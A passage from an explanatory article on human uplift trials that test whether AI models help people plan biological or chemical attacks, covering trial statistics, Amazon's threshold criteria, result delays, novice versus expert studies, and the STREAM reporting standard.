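| No effect | 0 | 135 |
| Everyone gains half a standard deviation | 0.5 | 621 |
| Weaker people gain most, and the spread shrinks by 20% | 0.5 | 89 |
| No average gain, but the spread grows by 30% | 0 | 1,051 |

An average gain of 0.5 can therefore accompany a more than fourfold increase in the number of exceptional performers, or a decrease. If AI mainly widens the spread, a trial that compares averages will detect no effect even though the number of exceptional performers rises nearly eightfold.

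Researchers can't count these people directly, because they should expect only about 0.1 of 75 controls to reach the level. They can compare the spread of scores in the two arms, but with 75 people in each, a 30% increase in spread would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time. Even a clear result would depend on the bell curve being accurate far beyond the scores of most participants.

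A more direct approach is to give a large pool of applicants a short test and run the trial on those who score highest. More than 2,000 people registered for Amazon's trial, and the top 5% of a pool that size could supply 100 participants. They would still be much less exceptional than one person in a thousand, but their results would be more informative about capable attackers than those of average volunteers.

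### Amazon's threshold criteria

The Threshold Exceedance Criteria, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 with the results of Amazon's trial, turn the general wording of safety frameworks into rules for a study. They specify who counts as a non-expert and which stages of an attack a plan must cover. The researchers would then conclude that the model provides uplift overall only if it met all of these conditions:

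- People with the model produce materially better plans than people with a search engine.
- Experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level instruction.
- More than 70% of the plans made with AI involve interactive scientific or technical instruction from the model.
- The estimated chances of delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties exceed rates based on past plots.

Despite the name, the framework's core criterion compares average scores between groups, not how many more people exceed a dangerous level of ability. The two conditions on instruction don't involve the control arm, so they measure the quality of the model's output instead of uplift. Because the model met both conditions in all four weapon domains, they did not help distinguish one domain from another.

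In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant effects in opposite directions for planning from scratch and for revising a plan. Their rule requires uplift in both tasks, so this result can't count as material uplift.

A trial could estimate exceedance directly by comparing the share of plans above a fixed mark in each arm, as OpenAI did when it counted scores of 8 out of 10, but sample size is again a problem. In a comparison the size of the biological part of Amazon's trial, if 5 of 49 plans were above the mark with AI and 2 of 90 without, the one-sided p-value would be 0.053, even though the share would be more than four times as high with AI.

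The 10% and 70% levels came from discussions with experts, and other experts might have chosen different ones. But developers who fix such levels in advance can't move them after seeing the results.

### Results that arrive late

Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR's post says four new frontier models launched during the trial. The newest Anthropic model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

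Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial first. The post, which gives its author's personal views, proposes a separate series of trials about twice a year, each testing several models. Developers would still run quick benchmarks before each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks.

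The post limits this proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers if a later trial finds a problem. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before release.

Two trials a year would provide a slow check on benchmarks, giving four comparisons between benchmark scores and uplift after two years. If success rates were as low as in the first trial and each arm had 75 people, each uplift estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Four estimates with that margin would be enough to detect a large jump in uplift, but not to convert benchmark scores into precise forecasts.

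The post argues that finding skilled staff, especially people who can run the operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost. Companies could pool their funding, or government institutes could run the trials. The post also says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if everyone in the AI arm gets one more chatbot, as in Active Site's trial, but estimating the new model's own effect would require another arm.

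The post also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the delay, but researchers should compare each group with controls recruited at the same time, because both the internet and the applicants will change.

Smaller studies can fit into a release schedule. Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons-acquisition planning gave participants up to two days, according to the Future of Life Institute, but its small groups made the estimates very uncertain. A good compromise would be to use long trials to find the steps where people get stuck, then test those steps quickly with each important new model. One such step could be choosing DNA fragments, which many AI users in Active Site's trial got wrong.

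### Novices or experts

Some critics argue that trials with novices test the wrong group because experts will benefit from AI first, so a developer that waits for novice uplift will react too late. Past attackers have also included people with scientific training, such as members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 300,000 have advanced biology training (about thirty years' worth of American biology PhDs at the current rate), and one person in a million wants to carry out an attack. That gives about 300 potential attackers without training and an average of 0.3 with it. If AI raises a trained attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.03 expected successes. A gain of 0.01 percentage points among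 untrained attackers would add the same number.

This argument shows that novice uplift could matter a great deal, but no feasible trial could detect a gain of 0.01 points. The gain could be exactly zero if some step remains impossible for novices. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can get any novices past the hardest step, and on whether trained people are as likely as others to want to attack.

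Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in an essay quoted by Transformer that AI might give average but malicious people an easy way to kill on a large scale, and that it might let experts do even more damage than they already could. Anthropic's two thresholds reflect a similar division, so a study that finds no uplift among novices can't show that a model is below the threshold for novel weapons.

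METR's post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, while acknowledging that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure. A crossover design would require fewer experts, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as success. These studies could also produce more dangerous knowledge than novice trials, so they need stricter oversight.

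### Acting on an uncertain result

Supporters of physical trials see them as a check on benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's post. Such scores suggested a large benefit for novices, but Active Site's trial did not find one. The post still warns that a trial like this shouldn't replace all other safety testing.

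In a February post explaining changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. It also says that the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

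Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, so it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Adding safeguards is a sensible default when uplift results are inconclusive and the possible harm is this large.

No trial can exclude a tiny effect, so a developer that demands proof of safety before relaxing its safeguards can never relax them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the safeguards' drawbacks. Some filters also block legitimate scientists, but METR's post argues that developers can reduce such drawbacks by building safeguards early and improving them with customer feedback. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial finds uplift may have to delay a release or go ahead without adequate protection.

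If a trial can't exclude large uplift, a company can reasonably keep its filters on, but the same evidence may be too weak to persuade others. Anthropic says its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. Governments and competitors will probably want stronger evidence before accepting more burdensome restrictions.

### What a developer should disclose

Outsiders can judge such decisions only if developers publish enough about the evidence. The first version of STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, formally covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. However, an appendix gives provisional advice on human uplift studies, based partly on interviews with people who have run them.

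According to the appendix, researchers should explain how they chose the task and measurements, and whether they consulted specialists. They should also define terms such as "novice", describe how they recruited participants, and report participants' experience and training with AI and how they tried to prevent contamination.

Under the main standard, developers should also explain how test results affected their decisions. They should state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this publicly or with a credible third party before testing. They should also say how much time their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For open-weight models, the forecast should also cover the next 12 to 24 months.

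If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the published report.

STREAM assesses reporting, not study quality, so a developer could comply fully while describing a trial too small to be useful. But it requires developers to name a result that would change their conclusion, which could expose a more basic gap, like the missing decision rule in OpenAI's 2024 trial.
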